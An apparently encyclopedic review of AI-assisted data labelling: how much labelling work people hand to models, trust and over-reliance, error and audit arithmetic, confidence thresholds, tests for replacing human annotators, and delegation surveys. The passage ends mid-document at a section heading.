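# AI-assisted data labelling: how much people delegate and whether they trust the system to label alone

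## What it means to let a model label data

In AI-assisted data labelling, a machine-learning model proposes a label for each item and a person accepts, changes or ignores it. A label is a short statement about an item, such as that a photograph contains a face, a scan shows a tumour, or a customer's message is a complaint. The person can also keep the model's labels without reading them, for some or all of the items. It then matters how much of the work people hand over and whether the model's accuracy justifies it.

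Many labels are used to train models. A telephone company that wants a chatbot to sort its messages collects hundreds or thousands of them and has people label each one with what the customer wants. It trains a model on some of the labelled messages and uses the rest to test how often the model's labels match the people's. Researchers also use labels to measure things, such as the share of a year's messages that complain about the network.

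The harm a labelling error does depends on how the labels are used. A wrong label in training data is one bad example among many, but in a test set it causes a correct answer to be scored as a mistake. If the model under test also wrote the test labels, the score measures only how closely its answers match its own labels. When labels are used for measurement, a consistent error, such as always labelling complaints as "Troubleshooting", distorts the published figure.

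Labelling data by hand is slow because someone has to make a decision about every item. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) asked 54 workers on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to sort 100 short customer messages under 21 labels within half an hour, or 18 seconds a message. Each worker was paid $4.25, plus two cents for each correct label in the main part of the task. At that rate, having 100,000 messages labelled once each would take 500 hours and cost $4,250 before bonuses. These workers needed no special training, and specialists such as radiologists cost much more. Commercial chatbots can also need hundreds or thousands of labels, and a person's idea of what a label means can drift as they work, so that two similar messages get different labels on different days.

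### One message, from manual work to full automation

One message in that study read "Why does my call drop every time I drive to work?" Its reference label, which the researchers treated as correct, was "Network Complaints". The list also included "Coverage Area Inquiry" and "Troubleshooting", which are both plausible.

With no help, a person reads the message, looks down an alphabetical list of 21 labels and picks one.

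A ranked suggestion shortens the list of labels a person has to consider. Desmond and colleagues represented each message as 512 numbers, with similar numbers for messages with similar meanings. They then used an algorithm that spreads labels from labelled messages to their unlabelled neighbours, giving a probability for each label. The worker saw the five most probable labels in order, each with a blue bar showing its probability, and could open the full list. The worker still makes the choice, which helps a great deal when the model is poor. The weaker of the study's two models, working from 21 labelled examples, ranked the right label first for only 44% of the messages but in the top five for 86%. For the stronger model, with 221 examples, the figures were 59% and 94%.

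A pre-annotation goes further by putting the model's first choice in the label field before the person opens the message. The person then changes the label only if they disagree with it. If the field says "Coverage Area Inquiry" but the customer is complaining rather than asking, the person has to notice the error and correct it. Seeing the model's label first also biases the person's judgement towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

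The labelling tool can also group messages into a batch, say forty about dropped calls, and offer to give them all the same label with one click. The person may have read five of them, and it is down to chance whether the commuter's message was one of those.

With a confidence threshold, the project keeps the model's label without a click or any other review whenever the model's own certainty score exceeds a set figure, such as 0.9, and sends everything else to people. If the model labels a message with a score of 0.93, nobody reads it, whether the label is "Network Complaints" or "Coverage Area Inquiry".

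In automatic labelling with spot checks, the model labels everything and a person then checks a random sample. With 200 checks in 10,000 messages, the commuter's message has a 2% chance of being checked, so an error in its label would probably go uncorrected. The sample does give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Because it is not selected by the model's score, it can also include the confident errors that a threshold misses. A spot check becomes a blind audit if the checker labels the sampled messages without seeing the model's answers.

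When no human takes part in the labelling, the model's labels go directly into the dataset. Large language models make this possible on the first day of a project because they can label data from written instructions, without any hand-labelled examples.

Projects mix these arrangements, and some move from one to the next. In one IBM system, for example, the person sees at checkpoints how well the model has matched their labels and can then let it label the rest.

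These arrangements can be placed on the ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens presented in 2000, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It runs from a computer that gives no help to one that decides and acts without the human. Labelling by hand is level 1. The list of five is close to level 3, where the computer narrows the options to a few. A pre-annotation is close to levels 4 and 5, where the computer suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. Labels above a threshold belong at about level 7 or higher, because the computer acts first and the person finds out afterwards, if at all. Labelling with no human is level 10. The middle levels fit only loosely, because the scale describes a single decision and a labelling project involves thousands. A threshold can put the commuter's message at one level and the next message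 at another.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is what a person does with the system, regardless of what they say about it. It can take the form of delegation or adoption. Delegation means using the model's label without a person seeing it first, as happens above a confidence threshold. Adoption means accepting the model's label after seeing it, as when a person leaves a pre-annotation unchanged. Gor and colleagues tested the two as separate choices, but much of the literature doesn't distinguish them. For example, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses "delegation" for any decision to accept an AI's output instead of acting independently, which includes adoption.

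*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery, defines trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a system expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. In labelling, this means believing that the system will label well enough for the purpose. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because people's behaviour also depends on their workload, the risk they perceive, the time they have, the effort of engaging the automation and their confidence in themselves.

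A person can distrust a system and still rely on it. Suppose a crowd worker who thinks the assistant is poor opens the commuter's message and finds "Coverage Area Inquiry" filled in. To correct it, she must open the full list and read through 21 labels for a reward of two cents if she is right, so she leaves it. Her click log looks the same as that of someone who trusted the model completely. Conversely, a researcher may believe that a model labels as well as her assistants do, and still have two assistants label everything because she expects a journal's reviewers to ask for it.

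Over-reliance means delegating or adopting labels that the person could and should have caught as wrong. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called this "misuse" and used "disuse" for the opposite failure, rejecting automation that would have helped. A wrong label in the dataset does not by itself prove over-reliance. Somebody who delegates 10,000 messages to a model with a 2% error rate gets about 200 wrong labels, which may be acceptable for a rough count of complaint types. Lee and See make the same point about imperfect automation in general.

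### Trust that matches ability

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's ability and distrust falls short of it. They also define resolution as how finely trust follows differences in ability, so a person who trusts the 44% model and the 59% model equally has poor resolution. Their term specificity refers to whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. For example, a model might be nearly perfect on "Recharge SIM" but close to guessing between "Network Complaints" and "Coverage Area Inquiry". Someone who trusts the model equally on all labels would then check the network and coverage labels too little and the SIM label too much.

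People seem to carry an overall impression of an AI from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. When a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but at roughly half the rate they would have if they had followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

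Delegation also depends on people's confidence in themselves. Lee and Moray showed in 1994 that operators use automation according to how much they trust it relative to their self-confidence. Lee's 1992 dissertation under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes the set-up. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, could take over by hand, and rated their trust and self-confidence as faults came and went. They tended to use automatic control when their trust was high and their self-confidence low, and manual control when the reverse was true. A statistical model that combined the two ratings over time with each operator's standing bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the controllers. The biases account for part of that, so the ratings alone would predict less.

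Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) call this the "confidence vs. trust hypothesis" in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. It may hold less well for newer systems. Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about the AI's accuracy influenced acceptance more than self-confidence did. According to their abstract, self-confidence still lowers reliance when those beliefs are held constant, but according to their introduction, it does not.

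If the comparison does carry over to labelling, people would keep the commuter's message, which anyone with a phone can judge, and give the model the scans or legal clauses they feel unsure about. They are least able to catch its mistakes on those items. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed just as well. A model trained on one person's labels is fairly similar to that automation.

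Trust also depends on what a person sees. In Lee's experiments, operators monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them. The converse is worrying because someone who trusts a system checks it less, sees fewer of its errors and goes on trusting it. Delegated labels are the extreme case because, without an audit, nobody sees them and so nobody has a reason to trust them less.

Before the handover the trouble may run the opposite way. A model that learns from a person's labels starts out poor and improves, and Lee and See report that unreliability at the start leaves trust and reliance lower even after the system gets better. The act of correcting may add to this. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 images from a simulated face detector, with 18 errors in every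 version of the task. One group only judged each result right or wrong. The other also redrew the boxes around faces, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from it. The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, held at 80% or fell. Somebody who has spent a week fixing pre-annotations might therefore distrust a model that is ready to work alone. (Might: this session took about 14 minutes, and the task was spotting faces.)

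### How researchers measure these things

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires or by asking people to estimate the system's accuracy, as Honeycutt and colleagues did after each round of images. The answers need careful interpretation. In one experiment in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), a study of face matching, the people who thought well of the system gained most from its help. But participants answered the questions after the task, so the experience could have influenced their answers, and the questions were about the system's capabilities rather than trust itself.

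Delegation is simpler to measure, as the share of items handed over. The share of suggestions that people accept, the obvious measure of adoption, can mislead because it counts correct and wrong suggestions alike. If the stronger model in the IBM study pre-annotates 100 messages, it gets 59 right and 41 wrong. Suppose two workers each accept 70 of those labels. The first accepts all 59 correct labels and 11 wrong ones, while the second accepts 45 correct and 25 wrong. Both have the same acceptance rate, but the first accepted 27% of the wrong suggestions and the second 61%.

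That last percentage, the share of wrong suggestions that workers accepted, is the usual sign of over-reliance, and calculating it requires reference labels. It overstates over-reliance because some workers would have wrongly picked "Coverage Area Inquiry" without the suggestion. Comparing them with a second group that labels the same messages unaided shows how many of the errors came from the suggestions. Desmond and colleagues instead compared people who had the weaker model with people who had the stronger one, reasoning that workers who simply copied the suggestions would do worse with the weaker model.

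No study measures belief, behaviour and the model's true accuracy together in a real project, so what a finding can show depends on the kind of evidence behind it.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | How accurate must a model be before its labels can stand unread? | Whether anyone would hand the work over |
| Surveys and interviews | What do people say they trust and would delegate? | What they do when the work is in front of them |
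| Experiments on handing over | When do people delegate, and does the choice follow the model's accuracy? | Whether choices in a short task hold over months |
| Experiments on reviewing | How often do people adopt wrong labels that they have seen? | How much they would delegate unseen |
| Records of working pipelines | What share of the labels do organisations hand over, and how does it change? | Why: trust, cost and deadlines look alike in a log |
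| Measurements of later effects | What do delegated labels do to research findings and to models trained on them? | Whether the people who delegated foresaw it |
| Tests of safeguards | Which checks catch errors, and at what cost in time? | Whether people keep up the checks once the test ends |

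## Calculating when a model can label alone

IBM Research built a labelling system that lets a person decide when to hand the work over to a model. *Semi-Automated Data Labeling* (Desmond, Duesterwald and colleagues, 2021) describes the version demonstrated at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2020. The person starts by labelling items by hand while the model trains on each decision. Once the model has enough labels to learn from, it recommends labels and automates some of the routine steps in the interface. The system tracks how often the person and the model agree and shows the result at a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the person can let the model label everything that remains or keep labelling.

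According to the demonstration's abstract, *AI Assisted Data Labeling*, the team was motivated by the concern that existing ways of automating labelling "can conflict with principles of trust and human agency". The abstract also lists two techniques that reduce the number of labels people must make by hand. Semi-supervised learning trains on unlabelled items as well as labelled ones. Active learning picks which items the person should label next, usually the ones where the model's predictions are least certain.

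*AI Assisted Data Labeling with Interactive Auto Label* (Desmond, Brachman and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates a successor that lets people hand over work in smaller pieces. The system groups items by predicted label, and the person reviews a group and applies the labels in bulk. It also displays metrics on how well it has assisted.

Reading five messages out of a batch of forty, as in the earlier example, is a weak check. Even if 17 of the forty labels were wrong, five messages picked at random would all be right about one time in twenty, and the five at the top of the screen are not a random sample. The check is helped by the fact that messages in a group tend to resemble each other, so a wrong label is often wrong for nearly all of them and the first message shows the error. It is riskiest for a mixed group, such as one with thirty complaints and ten questions about coverage.

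### How many errors a handover leaves

Whether to accept the offer at a checkpoint depends largely on how many wrong labels the dataset will contain afterwards. If d is the share of items that the person delegates, then:

total error = d × (model error on delegated items) + (1 − d) × (error left after review)

The error left after review has two sources. Reviewers miss some of the model's wrong labels, and they change some of its right labels to wrong ones. If the model is wrong on a share e of the reviewed items, and reviewers correct a share c of those errors and spoil a share s of the right labels, then:

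error left after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

In an invented example, a project has 10,000 messages and lets the model label 6,000 of them alone. The model gets 2% of these wrong, which leaves 120 errors. People review the other 4,000, where the model gets 15% wrong. They correct 70% of those 600 errors, leaving 180, but they also wrongly change 2% of the model's 3,400 correct labels, which adds 68. The reviewed messages therefore have 248 errors, and the whole dataset has 368, or 3.68%.

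About two thirds of those errors are in the items that people checked, as expected when the hard items go to people. A project worried about its error rate might therefore do better to improve its reviewing than to delegate less.

Delegating less can even leave more errors. If people reviewed all 10,000 messages with the same care, about 402 errors would remain, compared with 368 with delegation. On the 6,000 easy messages, they would remove 84 of the model's errors and introduce about 118 of their own. Review reduces errors only where the model's error rate is above s/(c + s), which is 2.8% with these numbers. The calculation assumes that reviewers correct and spoil labels at the same rates on easy and hard items, which is doubtful because people may well spoil fewer labels when the right answer is obvious.

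The formula also gives the number of errors added by delegating more. Suppose the model's error rate on the next 2,000 messages is 8%. Delegating them leaves 160 errors, while reviewing them leaves about 85. At 18 seconds a message, the pace that IBM's crowd workers had to keep, reviewing them takes ten hours and avoids 75 errors, or eight minutes of work per error. That may be worth the time for a test set, but it probably isn't for a rough count of complaint types.

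A project has to estimate the model's accuracy separately for the delegated messages and for the rest, along with how well its reviewers work. In the example, the two accuracies are 98% and 85%, and the decision depends on them rather than on the model's overall accuracy of 92.8%.

### Why agreement can flatter the model

Agreement between the person and the model can be used to estimate the model's accuracy only if the person would have given the same labels without the model's help.

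Take a model that is right on 85% of items, and a person who sees each suggestion before deciding. The person accepts all the right suggestions and half of the wrong ones. They agree with the model on 85% + 7.5% = 92.5% of items, and the model passes a checkpoint set at 90%. If the person accepts a share w of the wrong suggestions, the general relation is:

agreement = accuracy + (1 − accuracy) × w

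If a reviewer accepts half of the wrong suggestions (w = 0.5), a model with 80% accuracy just reaches the 90% agreement mark. If the reviewer accepts 70% of them, a model that is right two times in three reaches it. A reviewer who accepts every suggestion agrees perfectly with any model, including one that guesses. In the reviewing experiments covered in a later section, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted was well above zero.

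People check a system less when they trust it, so trust is likely to raise agreement further. The checkpoint then shows the higher figure as a reason to let the model label the rest.

It is unclear from the abstract by Desmond and colleagues whether the labeller could already see the recommendation when the system scored agreement. Agreement would be sound if the system compared the person's labels with hidden predictions during the manual stage. In the assisted stage, the labeller sees recommendations, so agreement would be inflated unless the system hid some of them. A designer can avoid the problem by withholding the suggestion on a random tenth of the items, say, and scoring agreement on those alone.

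Even when the person can't see the model's suggestions, agreement between them doesn't equal the model's accuracy, because the person makes mistakes too. If each is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on only a little over 90% of items, so a good model barely passes. Agreement can also overstate accuracy when the model has learned the person's habits. Someone who files every coverage question under "Troubleshooting" will train a model that does the same, and the two will agree on many wrong labels.

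### Which items the person sees

Active learning also biases the score. To improve the model as much as possible with each label, it sends the person the messages the model is uncertain about, so the model is less accurate on those messages than on all the messages together.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is right on 60% of 1,000 hard messages and 95% of 9,000 easy ones, or 91.5% overall. Active learning sends the person 200 messages, 160 hard and 40 easy. The model gets 134 of them right, so the person sees 67% accuracy and may keep labelling for weeks after the model was ready to label alone.

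This bias may not offset the inflation from visible suggestions, because the two need not be the same size. Active learning can also make the model seem more accurate than it is. It selects messages the model is unsure about, so the person sees hardly any of those the model labels wrongly with high confidence. Those mistakes will remain when the model labels alone.

The 2022 IBM system chooses items by representative sampling as well as active learning, which should give the model a wider range of examples early on. But even a sample that covers the main kinds of message doesn't give an unbiased error rate unless it is drawn at random. The simplest remedy is to draw a random sample at the start, have people label it without suggestions, and never train on it.

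### Confidence thresholds

A person at an IBM checkpoint can hand all the remaining items to the model, but with a confidence threshold the model labels only the items it scores highly enough. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses the usual way of setting that threshold. People label a validation set, a group of items held back for checking, and the model labels the same items and gives each a score. The threshold is the lowest score above which the model's labels are accurate enough.

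Vishwakarma and colleagues found that even seemingly bad models can label reasonable chunks of a dataset accurately. The stronger model in IBM's crowdwork study ranked the right label first on only 59% of messages, but it might be right nearly every time on "Recharge SIM" messages. A project with a well-placed threshold could use the model to label only those. The drawback they identify is that this can require a prohibitive number of human-labelled validation items.

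Amazon sells a labelling service that works this way. According to AWS's documentation page *Automate data labeling*, the service uses a human-annotated validation set to find a new threshold in every round of active learning, so that the expected accuracy of the automatically labelled items meets a preset requirement. Repeating the search makes sense because the model changes each time it is retrained, and a score of 0.9 may no longer correspond to the same accuracy.

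A model's scores are calibrated if they match how often its labels are right, so that about 90% of the labels it scores at 0.9 are correct. (Calibrated trust describes the person using the model.) A project that treats the score as a probability needs a calibrated model. If a calibrated model scores 1,000 messages at 0.95, it will get about 50 of them wrong. An overconfident model that gives those messages the same scores but is right on only 85% of them will get 150 wrong.

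Setting the threshold from human-labelled data makes the project less dependent on calibration, because the scores then only need to rank items roughly by how likely their labels are to be right. But the threshold is valid only for items like those in the validation set. If the telephone company launches a new tariff in March, the model may give messages about it wrong labels with scores above a threshold set on January's messages. Scores can also be calibrated on average but too high for "Network Complaints" and too low for "Recharge SIM". With one threshold for all 21 labels, the model would then label too many messages alone as "Network Complaints" and too few as "Recharge SIM".

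*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose the threshold with a guarantee on the error rate. The user picks a maximum share of wrong labels for the whole dataset and a small probability of exceeding it. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) summarises the rule: an item gets the model's label if the model's uncertainty is below a cut-off u, and an expert's label otherwise. The method estimates u from a small number of expert labels. It uses a cautious upper limit on the error instead of the observed error, in case the model happens to make few mistakes on that sample.

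The guarantee applies to the whole dataset and assumes that expert labels are correct. If experts label 40% of the items and the overall error limit is 5%, the model can be wrong on up to 8.3% of the items it labels alone. A project that studies only the model-labelled items would therefore need a stricter limit. If the expert labels come from hurried reviewers looking at pre-annotations, like those in the example above who left 6.2% of labels wrong, the true error could exceed the limit even when the mathematics is correct.

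### How large an audit has to be

Suppose that, after a handover, a checker examines a random sample of 300 delegated labels and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of all 300 being correct would be (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the checker can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any sample with no errors, this 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.

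| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Labels to check if none is wrong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A sample of 300 labels is about as informative for a dataset of six million labels as for one of 6,000, so auditing a large project takes little more work than auditing a small one.

However, finding no errors is a demanding standard. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, would get through 300 checks without an error only 22% of the time. One error in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. The 6,000 delegated messages in the earlier example had a 2% error rate, so a typical audit of 300 would find six errors, and the checker could then rule out only rates above 3.9%. A project team should decide before the audit how many errors it will accept, because it may be tempted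 to accept whatever result it gets.

Each extra test gives the model another chance to pass by luck, so the more checkpoints there are, the stricter each test should be. For example, a system might test the model at five checkpoints, with a fresh sample each time, and the person might hand over the labelling as soon as the model passes. If the model's error rate stays exactly at the limit, the model has a 5% chance of passing each test and a 23% chance of passing at least one.

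These calculations assume the checker catches every error in the sample. If the checker misses half of them, a clean audit of 300 only rules out an error rate above 2%. A checker who can see the model's label is likely to miss more, which is the reason for blind audits (covered in the section on safeguards).

The same arithmetic explains the prohibitively large validation sets that Vishwakarma and colleagues warn about. To show that labels above a threshold are at least 99% accurate, a project needs about 300 validation items above that threshold. If only a fifth of items score that high, people have to label about 1,500 items to get those 300.

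An audit is most likely to give false reassurance about rare classes. If 1% of the messages report a stolen phone, a random sample of 300 contains about three such messages, and about one sample in twenty contains none. Even if the model labels all three correctly, its error rate on stolen phones could be as high as 63%. A model that never used the stolen-phone label could still be wrong on only 1% of all messages.

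Checking the messages that the model labelled "Stolen Phone" reveals false alarms but not missed reports, which are scattered among the other 99% of messages. Someone would have to read 30,000 randomly sampled messages to find about 300 stolen-phone reports. Searching for likely cases by keyword or with a second model takes less reading, but doesn't find reports that both methods miss. For labels where a miss has serious consequences, it may be better for people to keep labelling the whole category of messages where such reports could turn up, whatever the overall error rate.

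### Comparing a model with several annotators

Calculating an error rate requires correct labels, which many tasks don't have. For example, people may disagree about whether a reply to a troubled teenager is supportive without any of them being plainly mistaken. For such cases, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a large language model (LLM) can replace human annotators. To pass, the LLM has to agree with a group of annotators about as well as they agree with each other.

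At least three people label 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the LLM labels the same ones. The researcher sets one person aside, say Ana, and scores her and the LLM on each item by the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, the score is based on how far apart the ratings are, and for free text, on how similar the texts are. The LLM's "advantage probability" is the share of items on which it scores at least as well as Ana, and Ana's is the share on which she scores at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both, so the two figures usually add up to more than 100%.

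Because an LLM costs much less than a person, the researcher subtracts an allowance from Ana's figure. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The researcher then uses a paired t-test to check whether the LLM's figure is significantly above Ana's reduced one. The researcher repeats this for each person, corrects for running several related tests, and counts how many people the LLM outperformed. If it outperformed at least half, Calderon and colleagues consider the replacement justified.

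The allowance can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items Ana and the LLM tie on 65, Ana does better on 20 and the LLM does better on 15. Ana's figure is 0.85 and the LLM's is 0.80. If Ana is a crowd worker, the allowance is 0.1, so the LLM has to beat 0.75, and its lead is too small to be significant (p is about 0.2). If she is an expert, the allowance is 0.2, so the LLM has to beat 0.65, and its lead is significant (p is about 0.007). The labels are identical in both cases, and the LLM did slightly worse than Ana. Calderon and colleagues defend the allowance as a reflection of cost, which is reasonable, but a reader who hears that an LLM "passed" should know how much worse than a person it could have been and still passed.

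They ran the test with six LLMs on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one LLM passed with at least one prompting method. Accuracy against the majority label did not reliably predict which LLMs would pass. On a task about how pairs of words relate, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time but still passed, because pairs of human annotators agreed with each other on just 33% of items. On a task that compared chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time but beat none of the three experts. Results also varied within a single dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the LLMs that could process images passed on colour features but had trouble with shape features, such as whether a border was irregular. Someone who tests only the pooled labels could miss this and delegate the shape judgements too.

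A pass is valid only under certain assumptions, the most basic being that the annotators' collective answer is the right standard. If the annotators share a misconception, an LLM that shares it will pass and one that has the facts right may fail. The test items also have to resemble the ones the LLM will go on to label. The LLM and its prompt have to stay the same after the test, so an unannounced update by the provider would invalidate the result.

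The annotators must also be suited to the task. When they disagree a lot, the comparison is noisy and even a good LLM will probably fail. Calderon and colleagues consider this useful because it can alert researchers to unclear instructions or unqualified annotators. An LLM is also more likely to fail when the test is small. GPT-4o beat half of the annotators on the full word-relation dataset, but only 17% on average when the researchers drew three annotators and 100 items at a time. With the allowance of 0.1, a suitable LLM typically needed 100 to 150 items to pass.

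Another limit is that the test compares the LLM with one annotator at a time, while many projects take a majority vote of three or more. In a vote, one person's odd judgements tend to drop out, but an LLM that labels alone repeats its odd judgements across the whole dataset. A pass is therefore good evidence that the LLM can replace one annotator in the group, and weaker evidence that it can replace the whole group.

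*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compares the LLM with a panel of human annotators. All three researchers who wrote the 2025 test also worked on this one. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items with at least three human labels each, swaps one human label per item for the LLM's, and measures whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. The new test works when different people have labelled different items, as often happens in crowdwork. Omar and colleagues state that the older test requires the same annotators on every item, although in several of the datasets from the original experiments, some annotators had not labelled every item.

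Omar and colleagues tried 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) when the prompt asked them to reason step by step, and in 95 (47%) when the best of five prompting techniques was used for each combination. The second figure may be a little high, because the best of several attempts can pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough for the test, which they recommend only where human agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also note that an LLM can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the annotators, because the human label it replaces comes from the whole pool. Where the minority's views matter, they propose running the test separately within each group.

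## Surveys and interviews: what people say they would delegate

People may be unwilling to let a model label alone even when it is accurate enough to do so. Several research teams have asked people how much of a task they would give to an AI. Hardly any asked about labelling, so most of this evidence comes from similar tasks.

### A hundred tasks and four factors

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, expected four factors to shape which tasks people would delegate to AI. Motivation covers how much a person enjoys or values the task. Difficulty covers the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill required, and confidence that a person can do it. Risk covers how likely failure is, how much harm it would do and whether someone is accountable for it. Trust covers the AI's ability, whether it would act in the person's interests, and how much the person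 needs to understand its reasons.

Lubars and Tan collected 389 tasks from AI conference papers, job descriptions, news coverage and daily life, and cut them to 100, ranging from brushing your teeth to ordering airstrikes. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States each got one task at random. They rated how much they agreed with statements about it, then chose one of four ways to divide the work between a person and AI. About half imagined doing the task themselves, and the rest imagined asking a qualified person to do it. Lubars and Tan call the second version the "expert" survey, but the respondents were not experts. After discarding careless answers, the researchers had 992 responses, or about five per task in each version.

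| Score | Who does the task | Nearest arrangement in labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person alone | Labelling by hand |
| 2 | The person leads and the AI assists | Ranked suggestions |
| 3 | The AI leads and asks the person when appropriate | Pre-annotation, or a confidence threshold |
| 4 | The AI alone | The model labels everything |

The most common choice in both versions was 2 (the person leads), and few people chose 4 (full automation). Lubars and Tan averaged the answers for each task and counted 3.5 or higher as an overall preference for full automation. None of the 100 tasks reached that threshold. This is a strict test with so few answers per task. If two out of five people choose 4 and the other three choose 2, the average is only 2.8.

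People also disagreed a great deal about the same task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among respondents was 0.06 when they imagined doing the task themselves and 0.17 when they imagined a qualified person doing it, so the average answer for a task is a poor guide to what a particular person would do.

Several of the tasks resemble labelling: flagging online hate speech, flagging fake news articles, detecting fake reviews, sorting legal documents for important information, and judging from the outside whether two people are friends, siblings or a couple. The paper gives no separate scores for these tasks. The project's website, *Task Delegability Survey Results*, has the individual responses, but five answers about hate speech are too few to support much of a conclusion.

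The paper gives scores for medical diagnosis, which is close to labelling a scan. In the version with a qualified person, diagnosing cancer averaged 2.0, planning its treatment 1.6 and explaining it to the patient 1.4. The order was the same for depression. People seem more open to a machine that classifies than to one that talks to the patient, but the gap between diagnosing and explaining was 0.6 for both illnesses, equivalent to three in five respondents moving their answer by one step.

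That fits the wider pattern, in which people wanted to hand over less of a task the more social skill or creativity it seemed to need (correlations of about −0.3 for social skill and between −0.2 and −0.3 for creativity). Most labelling needs little of either, so people might be more willing to delegate it than the average task on the list. Labelling hate speech could be an exception, since it depends on understanding how people talk to each other.

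Trust correlated most strongly with how much people wanted to delegate. The correlation for trust in the AI's ability was 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined a qualified person doing it. For trust that the AI would act in their interests, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.52. Neither motivation nor risk had a reliable correlation once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests. The highest correlation, 0.59, accounts for only about 35% of the variation in how much people wanted to delegate.

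These correlations don't show that trust causes people to delegate. Each respondent saw only one task, so somebody who likes AI in general would tend to give high scores for both trust and delegation. Lubars and Tan acknowledge that they could not separate this general attitude from views about the task. Question order may also have strengthened the correlations, because the statements about trust came just before the question about delegation.

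### Surveys since language models arrived

Lubars and Tan ran their survey before anyone could paste a message into a chatbot and ask for a label, so few respondents could have tried the kind of delegation they were judging. Lubars and Tan told them to think of an AI agent as a computer, machine, robot or another form of automation.

Jin and Uchida (2024) followed people's preferences over three years using the same four factors. According to the summary in *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025), people were more likely to delegate routine tasks that they had little motivation to do, and tended to keep risky or socially sensitive ones. Most labelling would fall into the first group. Respondents also became more conscious of risk as they learned what AI could and could not do, so experience with AI doesn't necessarily make people more willing to delegate.

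Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, compared how much human involvement workers wanted in 844 work tasks with how much AI experts considered necessary. Workers wanted more than the experts considered necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the remaining quarter or so. Labelling may belong to that last group, since PPC Land's *Workers seek AI automation for low value repetitive tasks study finds*, a trade-press account of research on workers' preferences, lists simple data manipulation among the tasks that consistently got high ratings for automation. If so, the danger is over-reliance.

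*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent survey. Between April and July 2026, the researchers questioned 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine scenarios, each from a different area of life, such as travel, money and mental health. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional work.

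People who trusted the AI more again wanted more automation. The evidence is better than in 2019 because the analysis adjusts for people's general attitude to AI, how often they use language models and several other factors, but it is still a correlation between two answers from the same person. The analysis also adjusts for how far people wanted the AI to lead, which is close to how much they wanted to delegate. That adjustment could hide part of the association with trust.

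Wheeler and colleagues conclude from people's written answers that they often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human stays involved or has the final say. The counts only partly support this. People asked for help, advice or collaboration in about 66% of the answers, and asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48% (an answer could include both). They explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override the result in only 8.8%. Some may have taken that right for granted, but designers of labelling tools shouldn't assume that users who want to stay involved also plan to check the labels.

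None of these surveys lets people choose to give some items to a model and the rest to a person, which is the choice that matters most in labelling. Someone who wants a person to lead on hate speech might be happy to let a model label the 60% of posts that are obvious. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* comes closest, with a scale from "none" to "the entire amount", but "a lot" of a task could mean most of the items or most of the steps on each one.

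### Researchers who had just tried a tool

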